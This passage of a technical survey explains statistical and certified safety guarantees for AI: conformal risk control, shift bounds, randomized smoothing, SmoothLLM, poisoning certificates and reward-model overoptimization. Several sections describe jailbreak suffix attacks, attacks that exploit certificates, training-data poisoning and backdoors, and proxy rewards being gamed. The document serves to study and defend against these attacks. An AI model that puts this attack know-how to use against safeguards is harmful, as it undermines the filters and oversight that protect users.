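Many safety questions concern an average loss, such as the share of unsafe replies that get past a filter. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as a setting λ becomes stricter. Their rule picks the least strict setting for which

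(total loss on the calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For example, let the loss be 1 when an unsafe reply gets through and 0 otherwise. With 499 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the total loss plus 1 can be at most 25, so the developer relaxes the filter until just before a 25th unsafe reply would get through.

The added B is the largest loss the new case could have. The average loss over all 500 cases, including the new one, is therefore at most 5% at the chosen setting. A developer who could see all 500 cases could pick the least strict setting that keeps their average loss at or below 5%. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 500, so its expected loss at that setting is at most 5%. The real developer's setting is at least as strict, and a stricter setting never raises the loss, so the new case's expected loss is also at most 5% there. Conformal prediction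 is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rule on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp's pixels on average. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on another 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

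This guarantee assumes that the loss never rises as the filter gets stricter. A loss that counts both unsafe replies let through and harmless replies blocked can fall and then rise. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Replacing each loss with its highest value at that setting or any stricter one restores the guarantee, but often makes the chosen setting too strict. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts, showing that a never-rising loss makes the rule stable and that stability is enough to control the risk, so other stable rules can qualify too. The problem can also arise when a developer tunes how boldly an AI agent acts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this tuning and notes that the expected loss need not fall steadily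 as the policy becomes more cautious.

A reader also needs to know the denominator of the percentage. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, study systems that try a cheap model first and pass a question on if the model's confidence is low. In their example, a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, so it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's risk even though 20% of its answers are wrong. They compare methods at a risk budget of 0.45, which lets the system accept wrong answers to almost half of all questions. The guarantee is valid at that budget but too weak for most safety applications.

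### How much coverage a shift can cost

Suppose the calibration scores come from a distribution P and the scores in use come from a distribution Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. This distance also appears in the derivation of CPO's bound.

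A short argument in Correia and Louizos (2025), *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, turns this distance into a mismatch term. Once the developer has fixed the threshold q, "the new score is at most q" is an event, so its probability under Q is lower than under P by at most the total variation distance d. The same is true after averaging over calibration sets. Therefore

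coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d.

The distance is added to the permitted error rate, so a distance of 0.05 weakens a 90% guarantee to 85%. This raises the permitted error rate from 10% to 15%, which may be tolerable. But if the target error rate was 1%, the same distance permits 6%, six times as much.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound in which every case may have its own distribution and cases may depend on one another:

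coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R, Rⁱ).

Here R is the list of all n + 1 scores, and Rⁱ is the same list after the new case has traded places with calibration case i. If the data are exchangeable, the swap does not change the list's distribution, so every distance is zero. The developer assigns in advance a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 to each calibration case, and w̃ᵢ is that weight divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights. The bound's generality makes it looser. For independent cases, the distance between R and Rⁱ can be almost twice the distance between the two individual scores, so for the shift of 0.05 with equal weights this bound guarantees only about 80%.

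The weights let a developer rely more on recent cases. Suppose each case counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it, and the users changed abruptly at some point. The loss of coverage is then at most 0.99 to the power of the number of cases since the change. This limit is 13 percentage points after 200 cases and under 1 point after 500. However, the new case then has at least 1% of the total weight, however many old cases there are. The method therefore returns the whole scale for any error target below 1%, so a developer who adapts this quickly can't also certify that a harm is rarer than that.

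Barber and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on real data with full conformal prediction, a variant that refits the model for every candidate answer instead of holding data back. Their 90% ranges for electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years contained the true value 85.2% of the time. When they shuffled the data, which makes them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%. Weighting the unshuffled data as just described raised coverage to 89.0% but made the ranges slightly wider. The loss was larger for the 2020 US presidential election. Ranges calibrated on counties in the Eastern time zone contained the true change in the Democratic vote for only 74.3% of the other counties, an error rate of 25.7% instead of the nominal 10%.

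### Distances that a developer can estimate

Comparing two samples of continuous scores directly does not give the total variation distance between their distributions. The samples will almost never share an exact value, so they look completely different even when they come from the same distribution. Estimating the distance requires the two probability densities, which Correia and Louizos call impractical. Barber and colleagues expect developers to choose weights from rough knowledge, for example that drift is gradual, and leave open whether anyone can tell from the data that coverage will hold. They note that if new cases bear no resemblance to the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

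The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easier to estimate than the total variation distance. It is the largest difference, over all values t, between the share of scores at or below t under P and the share under Q. Coverage depends only on whether a score is at or below a threshold, so the other events included in total variation are irrelevant. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove that the loss of coverage is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance when the scores are independent and continuous and the calibration scores share one distribution. This distance is never larger than the total variation distance and can be far smaller. In their example, the calibration scores are fixed at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and the new score can take any value in between. Every total variation distance is then 1, and the total variation bound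 for independent cases permits a loss of nearly 200 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. With 1,000 calibration cases, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound for a slightly adjusted threshold permits a loss of 0.15 points.

Estimating this distance still requires labelled cases from use. With 1,000 scores from before release and 1,000 from after, the estimate is within about 0.09 of the true distance with 95% confidence. But a developer could use the same 1,000 labelled cases from use to estimate the error rate directly, to within about 2 percentage points, and would then hardly need the bound.

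Optimal transport can work without the new labels. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Correia and Louizos bound the coverage gap by multiplying this distance by the peak density of the calibration scores. Without labels, they use the fact that a classifier scores every possible label. For a new reply, the developer doesn't know whether "safe" or "unsafe" is the right label, but knows the score for each, and one of them is the true score. The true distribution therefore lies between the one formed by taking the lower score for every reply and the one formed by taking the higher.

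These bounds have two weaknesses for safety reporting. First, their main form limits the gap averaged over every possible target from 0% to 100%, which can hide a large gap at some targets. For example, a gap of 10 points at targets between 85% and 95%, and none elsewhere, averages 1 point. An appendix to Correia and Louizos's paper and *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) both give bounds for a single target. Second, the unlabelled version can be loose. A classifier that is 99% sure a reply is safe might score the two labels 0.01 and 0.99, which leaves the true score almost unconstrained. Correia and Louizos therefore also try a narrower bracket, with labels drawn from the classifier's own probabilities at one end and random labels at the other. This bracket usually contained the true distribution in their tests, but it would not if the classifier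 confidently passed a new kind of harm. They use the bounds mainly to choose better weights for the calibration cases, and a loose bound can still be useful for that.

### One calibration set for every user

Even without any shift, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer draws only one and applies the resulting threshold to every user. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee does not rule out an unusual calibration set that leads to errors on nearly all future cases.

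For independent, continuous scores, one can calculate how much true coverage varies between calibration sets. With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, about one calibration set in twelve gives a true coverage below 80%. With 999 cases, the true coverage lies between about 88% and 92% for 95% of calibration sets. A developer who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold covers at least 90% of new cases can take roughly the 915th smallest of the 999 scores instead of the 900th. With plentiful calibration data, this stricter guarantee therefore raises the threshold only slightly. A report that quotes a conformal guarantee should state whether it holds on average across calibration sets or with a given confidence for the particular threshold used.

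### Uneven coverage across users

The guarantee is also an average over users. If a filter has 95% coverage for nine-tenths of its users and 45% for the remaining tenth, its overall coverage is 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) identifies minority groups as likely to have lower coverage, because the model's training data contains fewer examples of them. When coverage is uneven, the overall figure also depends on the mix of users. If the smaller group grows to three-tenths of users, overall coverage drops to 80%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged.

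Ideally the guarantee would hold for each individual. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that exact individual guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the data, and look for weaker ones that are achievable. Perhaps the simplest relaxation, according to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), is to guarantee coverage for groups, which the developer names in advance. "Mondrian" conformal prediction does this by dividing the calibration set by group and computing a separate threshold for each. Every group then needs enough calibration cases, and a group that nobody named gets no guarantee of its own.

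A developer who keeps a single threshold can still bound how far coverage falls for a particular group. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) shows that the coverage gap for people with given characteristics is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between their scores and everyone's. If that distance is 0.3 for one group, a 90% guarantee overall means at least 60% coverage for that group. Unlike the distance between old and new users, the developer can estimate this distance before release, because the calibration set already contains labelled cases from the group. It is probably the easiest mismatch term in conformal prediction to publish.

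### Conformal Arbitrage: choosing between helpful and safe replies

Conformal guarantees, like that of High-Confidence Safe RLHF, do not limit measurement error. How much that matters depends on where an application gets its labels.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses risk control to decide when a helpful but careless model may act alone. A "Primary" model scores the possible replies for helpfulness. If the top reply leads the next by more than a threshold λ, the system uses it. Otherwise a "Guardian", which can be a safer model or a person, chooses among the replies whose scores are within λ of the top. A larger λ sends more decisions to the Guardian, and conformal risk control finds the smallest λ that keeps the expected loss within a budget.

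Overman and Bayati's safety experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 90,000 prompts with two replies each. Annotators marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and rated the severity of any safety violation from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept the 3,552 pairs in which the severity ratings differed and the more helpful reply was not the safer one. In each of 30 trials, they calibrated on 500 pairs and tested on another 500. The Primary was GPT-4.1, instructed to ignore safety. The loss was the excess severity, which is the severity of the chosen reply minus that of the less severe one.

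| Risk budget | Mean excess severity (± standard deviation over trials) | Chose the reply annotators found more helpful | Sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.676 ± 0.033 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 ± 0.070 | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.40 | 0.379 ± 0.064 | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.161 ± 0.021 | 27.0% | 82.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 ± 0.022 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% |

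The mean loss stayed within every budget, as the theorem predicts. At the same average severity, the system chose the more helpful reply 1 to 4 percentage points more often than a random split between Primary and Guardian would. The gain is modest, perhaps because GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators about helpfulness in just over half of these pairs. At the strictest budget, the Guardian decided 92% of cases, so a company with a human Guardian would save little work.

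Individual trials were less reliable than the mean. At a budget of 0.40, the average loss was 0.379, with a standard deviation of 0.064. If the results follow a bell curve, more than a third of the trials exceeded the budget. Some of the variation between trials comes from testing on only 500 pairs.

The experiment tests the routing rule, not the quality of the safety judgment, because the Guardian picked whichever reply had the lower severity rating from annotators. A real Guardian has no such ratings for a new reply and will make mistakes. The safety annotations also seem to disagree with each other. In the selected pairs, the more helpful reply is never the one marked safer, yet the Guardian picked the more helpful reply in 15.6% of cases. If the selection worked as Overman and Bayati describe, the reply with the lower severity rating was not the one marked safer in those cases. Selecting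 pairs where helpfulness and safety conflict probably concentrates these disagreements, so the rate in the whole dataset may be much lower. Even so, a guarantee of 0.10 on one safety label is hard to interpret when another label for the same replies disagrees this often.

The selection also limits where the threshold applies. If a company calibrated on these hard pairs and then served ordinary prompts, exchangeability would fail from the start.

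### How many replies until an unsafe one

A prompt that yields a safe reply once may yield an unsafe one on the thousandth try. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) therefore study T, the number of replies a model can generate for a given prompt before the first unsafe one. They look for a lower bound L, specific to each prompt, such that T is at least L for 90% of new prompts.

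Such a bound is much lower than the average waiting time. If each reply has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe reply takes 1,000 tries on average but has about a 10% chance of arriving within 105. The best 90% bound for that prompt is therefore 106.

T is often too large to observe. A developer who stops after 500 safe replies knows only that T is above 500. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods, known as survival analysis. A model first predicts several candidate bounds for each prompt, from low to high. The method then uses the calibration prompts to choose the highest bounds that keep the estimated share of prompts that fail before their bound at or below 10%.

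Checking a predicted bound of 500 can take 500 replies, so the method tests only a random selection of calibration prompts, each up to its predicted bound or a fixed cap. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four prompts in the estimate. To keep the estimate stable, the chance of selection falls with the square root of the predicted bound, so a prompt with a bound four times as large is half as likely to be selected. The developer must fix these chances before seeing any replies, since adjusting them during testing would bias the result.

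The theorem holds with a chosen confidence over the calibration data, which is stronger than an average over calibration sets. It subtracts a term for sampling error from the 90%:

√((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / m),

where m is the number of calibration prompts, δ is the permitted chance of an unlucky draw, and γ is the largest number of prompts that any one prompt can stand for. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, as in their main experiment, and δ = 5%, the guarantee is about 87% if γ is 1 and 72% if γ is 10. Once γ passes roughly 50 it is vacuous.

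For that experiment, Davidov and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. They gave the first half of each sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and had it write the rest. This produced about 30 million replies, which a toxicity classifier called Detoxify labelled safe or unsafe. Over five runs on one split of the data, the bounds' coverage was close to 90% at every budget, and the bounds became more informative as the budget grew. Uncalibrated bounds from the prediction model were too cautious. A simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

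Developers could use such bounds to set usage limits or to pick out prompts that need stronger checks. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that these uses are seriously restricted because the 90% coverage is an average over all prompts. A developer who relaxes checks on the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume 90% coverage for those prompts. The theorem also assumes that prompts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but the replies to a single prompt can depend on each other in any way.

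The experiment treated Detoxify's labels as correct because people could not have read 30 million replies. In the example with the bound of 106, if the classifier flags only half of the replies that a person would call unsafe, the real chance of an unsafe reply is 2 in 1,000. The probability that the first 105 replies are all safe is then 81%, not 90%. Davidov and colleagues propose measuring this effect by checking the bounds against human annotations.

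## Theory: what a robustness certificate covers and what it leaves out

Conformal guarantees apply to new cases that resemble the calibration cases. An attacker who searches for an input on which a filter fails breaks that assumption. Robustness certificates are meant for this situation. A certificate is a proof, sometimes holding only with high probability, that a model's output will not change under any input change in a stated set, however an attacker chooses it.

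### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a model's answer. An image classifier can switch from a correct label to a wrong one after an alteration too small for a person to see. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later defeated most defences that had seemed to work. Testing a defence against known attacks shows its empirical robustness, but a certificate also covers attacks nobody has tried.

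A proof needs a mathematical definition of what the attacker can do. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains every input within some distance r of the original. The most common distance, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change each of 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

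The norm ball is itself a surrogate for visual similarity. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but can lie far outside the ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that security research on a set of attacker rules should include at least one realistic example of where those rules would apply.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one whose answers change only gradually with the input. The smoothed classifier's answer is the one that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

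1. Make a few noisy copies of the image (100 in their experiments) by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Take the base classifier's most common answer as the candidate.
2. Make many new noisy copies (100,000) and count how often the base classifier gives the candidate answer.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit p on the candidate's true vote share. The chance that the true share is below p is at most 0.1%.
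4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change shorter than 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The formula is for two classes, but it stays valid for more if we treat all classes except the predicted one as a single class.

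The formula works because a move of a given length can lower the vote share only so far. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, with 90% of the cloud on the candidate's side of the base classifier's boundary, and when the attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote share falls fastest if the boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. Even then, a move of length d leaves a vote share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. A move of 0.3 leaves at least 75%, and a move of 0.64 leaves 50%, which is no longer a majority. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, and nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about it.

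Estimating the vote share from samples makes the radius smaller. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the candidate answer, the lower limit on the vote share is about 0.87, and the radius drops from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. The procedure is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one picture from ImageNet, a large standard dataset.

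Bound propagation starts from the range of values that each pixel can take within the ball and computes, layer by layer and without adding noise, a range that must contain every neuron's output. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, it is certain that no change within the ball can alter the answer. However, the ranges tend to be wider than necessary, and the method needs access to the network's internals and a lot of memory, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. Like smoothing, it can fail to certify an input even when no successful attack exists.

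### Quantities that a developer can report

The failure probability is the chance that a certificate is false because of an unlucky sample. At 0.1% per image, the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified should produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average. The abstention rate falls as the number of noisy copies rises. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per prediction and on 1% with 10,000.

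Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. With the best noise level for each radius, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognize. The classifier tuned for a radius of 0.5 correctly labelled 67% of unaltered pictures, and the one tuned for 3.0 labelled 44% correctly.

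At a radius of 0.5, the error rate on unaltered pictures is 33%, and an attacker confined to the ball can raise it to at most 51%. The mismatch term, which is the error added by the distribution shift such an attacker causes, is therefore at most 18 percentage points. There is also sampling error, because with 500 pictures the certified accuracy is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction.

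It also matters whether the guarantee holds for each input or only on average. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the smoothing computation with a test that needs far less compute, and sets the test's threshold using conformal risk control. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, this cut network runs per image from 2,000 to 51, but the share of images certified fell from 70% to 56%. The test is guaranteed to approve an altered input with a flipped answer in at most 5% of all cases, on average. If it approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approved answers could have been flipped by an attacker. Ordinary smoothing limits the corresponding risk for each input to the small failure probability.

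### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy against the worst attack in the ball. Accuracy under known attacks is an upper limit, since the worst attack is at least as damaging as any already tried. A developer who reports both shows the range in which the worst-case accuracy lies.

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, reports both. Two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, classify a network connection as normal or as a type of attack from a text description. An intruder can freely set some features of the connection, such as the sizes of the packets sent, so Li adds noise only to those features. On two datasets, training on noisy examples raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 from 14–57% to 68–100%. On a third dataset, certified accuracy stayed at 10% or less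 until Li doubled the number of noisy training copies.

Li then created altered connections that fooled a simpler classifier and tried them on the smoothed models. The attack could change each controllable feature by up to 0.05. The last row of the table is the row above it multiplied by the share of all connections each model classified correctly before the attack (79% and 88%).

| | CIC-IDS-2018 data, Qwen3 | HIKARI-2021 data, Llama 3 |
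|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.05 | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| Certified accuracy at the L2 radius that covers the attack | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers that survived the attack | 91.4% | 98.4% |
| Approximate accuracy under attack, over all connections | 72% | 87% |

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by about 5 points on each dataset when both are calculated on the same basis. The unadjusted differences are larger, at 24 points for the first dataset and 17 for the second, because the two figures have different denominators, as Li points out. Certified accuracy counts every connection, while the survival rate used for accuracy under attack counts only those the model classified correctly before the attack.

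The figures also use different norms, and correcting for that widens the differences again. The attack limits the largest change to any one feature (the L∞ norm), whereas the certificate limits the L2 distance. Changing all 14 controllable features of the first dataset by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 0.05 × √14 = 0.19, well outside a radius of 0.05. At the radius that covers the whole attack, certified accuracy is 55% for the first dataset and 65% for the second. Accuracy against the worst attack of this size is therefore roughly 55% to 72% and 65% to 87%, respectively. The upper ends could be too high, because an attack designed for the smoothed models might succeed more often.

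Li also tested changes of up to 0.15 per feature. To cover these, the certificate would need a radius of 0.56 for the first dataset and 0.75 for the second. With Li's 200 noisy copies and noise of 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.46. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing against this larger attack, although 91% and 100% of the initially correct answers stayed correct under it.

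### Does certification imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same. It does not show that the answer is right, or that nobody has already tampered with the input.

Certified wrong answers are common. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of the images, but only 56% were both certified and correctly labelled, so one certificate in five belonged to a wrong label even without an attacker. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can also produce such cases on purpose, with natural-looking changes larger than the certified radius. A large radius is not a reliable sign that an input is genuine, because on one standard set of small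 pictures the altered versions received larger certificates on average than the originals. On ImageNet, the altered versions' certificates were mostly smaller.

Cullen and colleagues also describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input with a vote share of 0.75. With noise of 0.5, it would have a certified radius of 0.34 on every input despite being useless, which is a good reason not to report the share of inputs certified on its own. Certified accuracy is less misleading because it counts only correct answers, but readers still need to compare it with the score of a constant answer. With three equally common classes, the constant classifier would score 33%, as Li's Llama 3 did on a three-class dataset before training on noise. Computing certified accuracy also requires correct labels, which a developer has for test data but usually not for live inputs.

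Experiments support the claim that certificates can help attackers. In *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an attack that used certificates found the smallest alteration 74% more often than comparable attacks did. The attacker had detailed access to the model and a certificate for every input tried. A table of certified accuracy by radius reveals much less, so these results give less reason to withhold one.

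The *Position* paper also proves a general version of the norm problem in Li's data. An L2 radius of r covers simultaneous changes to d features only if each change is at most r/√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Changing every value by one brightness step gives an L2 distance of about 1.5, which is outside the range of a certificate with a radius of 0.5.

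One could reply that certificates do what they are defined to do. Ghiasi and colleagues agree that the certificate on a mislabelled picture is technically correct, since no small change would alter the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security without making a system fully secure. They worry that people will take the word "guarantee" too literally and neglect other protections. They infer this from how researchers present certificates and do not test how users respond, so their prediction about users is less well supported than their mathematical points. Those points are enough to show that safety reports need to give the norm, the accuracy and the abstention rate alongside a certified radius.

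### SmoothLLM: a certificate for prompts

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for prompts because text consists of discrete tokens. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes random characters instead. It defends against jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to produce content it was trained to refuse. In one common type, an algorithm searches for a string of characters that makes the chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to it. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each, and collects the chatbot's replies. A classifier labels each reply as a successful jailbreak or not, and the user receives a reply that agrees with the majority.

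Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the classifier and limits the attacker only by distance. The original SmoothLLM certificate needs the further assumption that an attack string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter chatbots. The attacks' success rate fell as more characters changed but did not drop abruptly to zero.

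They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with a probability of at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. Let s be the probability that a single altered copy gets a safe reply. Then

s ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the changed characters fall within the attack string).

The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies get safe replies, which is a standard binomial probability.

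To choose k and ε, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a curve to the measured success rates. For one combination of chatbot, attack and way of changing characters, the fit is

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The curve falls below 5% at k = 6. Suppose the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of them at random. At least six of the changes fall within the string about 98% of the time, so s is at least about 0.93. With ten copies, the formula then gives a success probability above 99.99%, compared with the 95% target in their example.

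As a mismatch term, the fitted curve estimates how far real attacks depart from the original assumption, but it does not bound that departure. In the theorem, ε describes one particular attack string, whereas the curve averages over many. The proof is correct for a string that meets its assumption, but an average can't show that every string does. Suppose 5% of attack strings survive any change of characters and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is then 5%, which fits ε = 0.05. But extra copies do nothing against the strings that always survive, so the defence succeeds against only 95% of attacks, not 99.99%.

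The curve also depends on the details of the defence. When SmoothLLM changed a block of adjacent characters instead of scattered ones, the success rate levelled off at about 4%. Getting it below 5% would take 28 changed characters, more than the 24 that the defence changes in the example.

Different families of attack also gave different fits. Attacks that depend on an exact string of characters lost their effect quickly, while those that depend on the meaning of a request faded more slowly and levelled off higher. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore advise developers to refit the curve for each threat, and they acknowledge that the curve may not carry over to other models. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the original certificate does not apply if an attack's effect does not depend on a short, fragile piece of text. In that case, the chatbot's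 own safety training is the main protection. The certificate also assumes the classifier's labels are correct, so any harmful reply that the classifier misses adds measurement error.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model by adding harmful examples to its training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies how many training examples an attacker would have to change to affect a reply. The method splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token (a word or piece of a word).

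Each changed example affects only one model. In the worst case, that model's vote moves from the leading token to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes is therefore safe against k changed examples. If 20 models split 15 to 3 between the top two tokens, the lead of 12 protects against five changes.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability: nothing in the reply changes. This is often stricter than safety requires, because many changes of wording are harmless. They therefore also certify validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose that 20 models split their votes 7, 7 and 6 among three harmless openings. Changing a single example could alter which opening wins, so the result is not stable. But a harmful opening that starts with no votes could win only if the attacker controlled at least five models.

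The difference was large in their experiments. They trained 20 copies of each of three small language models on a public dataset of human preferences. With five changed examples, the first token was provably stable for 45–70% of prompts, depending on the model, and provably not the chosen harmful token for 96–99%. With nine changed examples, the most that a vote among 20 copies can withstand, the figures fell to 10–46% for stability and 26–55% for validity.

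Using more models can give stronger certificates but takes more computation. In a test of an agent that chooses software tools, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models on 100 examples each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the agent choose the wrong tool. On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would avoid most of the delay. The system picked the correct tool in only 67% of cases, so here too a robust answer may be wrong.

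The voting method resisted practical attacks much better than its certificate guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker altered a tenth of the preference data, which is enough to reach all 20 models, so the certificate no longer gives any guarantee. At the higher of two randomness settings, the attacks succeeded in 3% to 49% of cases against single models, but in less than 6% against the voting models. As with Li's results, the gap between the guarantee and the observed performance reflects both how conservative the proof is and how weak the attacks are, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

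These certificates do not cover jailbreaks, since a jailbreak needs no change to the training data. Ghitu and Wicker also leave open the problem of backdoors, in which poisoned data teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors by extending smoothing to both the training data and the input, but its bounds are looser than necessary for most choices of divergence. A validity certificate also covers only the harmful wording the developer specified, so each rewording of the same dangerous instruction needs its own certificate.

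## Controlled experiments: the gap under training pressure and on new data

A proof can bound part of the gap, but finding its size requires an experiment. The experiment must measure both the surrogate and something closer to the real outcome, such as correct answers or human labels. Researchers have either trained a model against the surrogate and checked whether the other measure also improved, or kept the model fixed and applied a threshold calibrated on one dataset to another.

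### A reward model in place of human raters

Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model ranked pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these rankings. Then they optimized a language model's replies against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

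They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new and the original distribution of replies, the gold score's gain followed

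- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more rankings gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 rankings the proxies were hardly better than chance.

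Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would still rise. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must be worse in the replies that optimization favours.

Both models score the same replies, so the part of the gap that grows here is measurement error. Optimization increases this error by shifting the replies toward those that the proxy overrates. The experiment treats another reward model's scores as the truth, so the results don't show how much harm people would have found.

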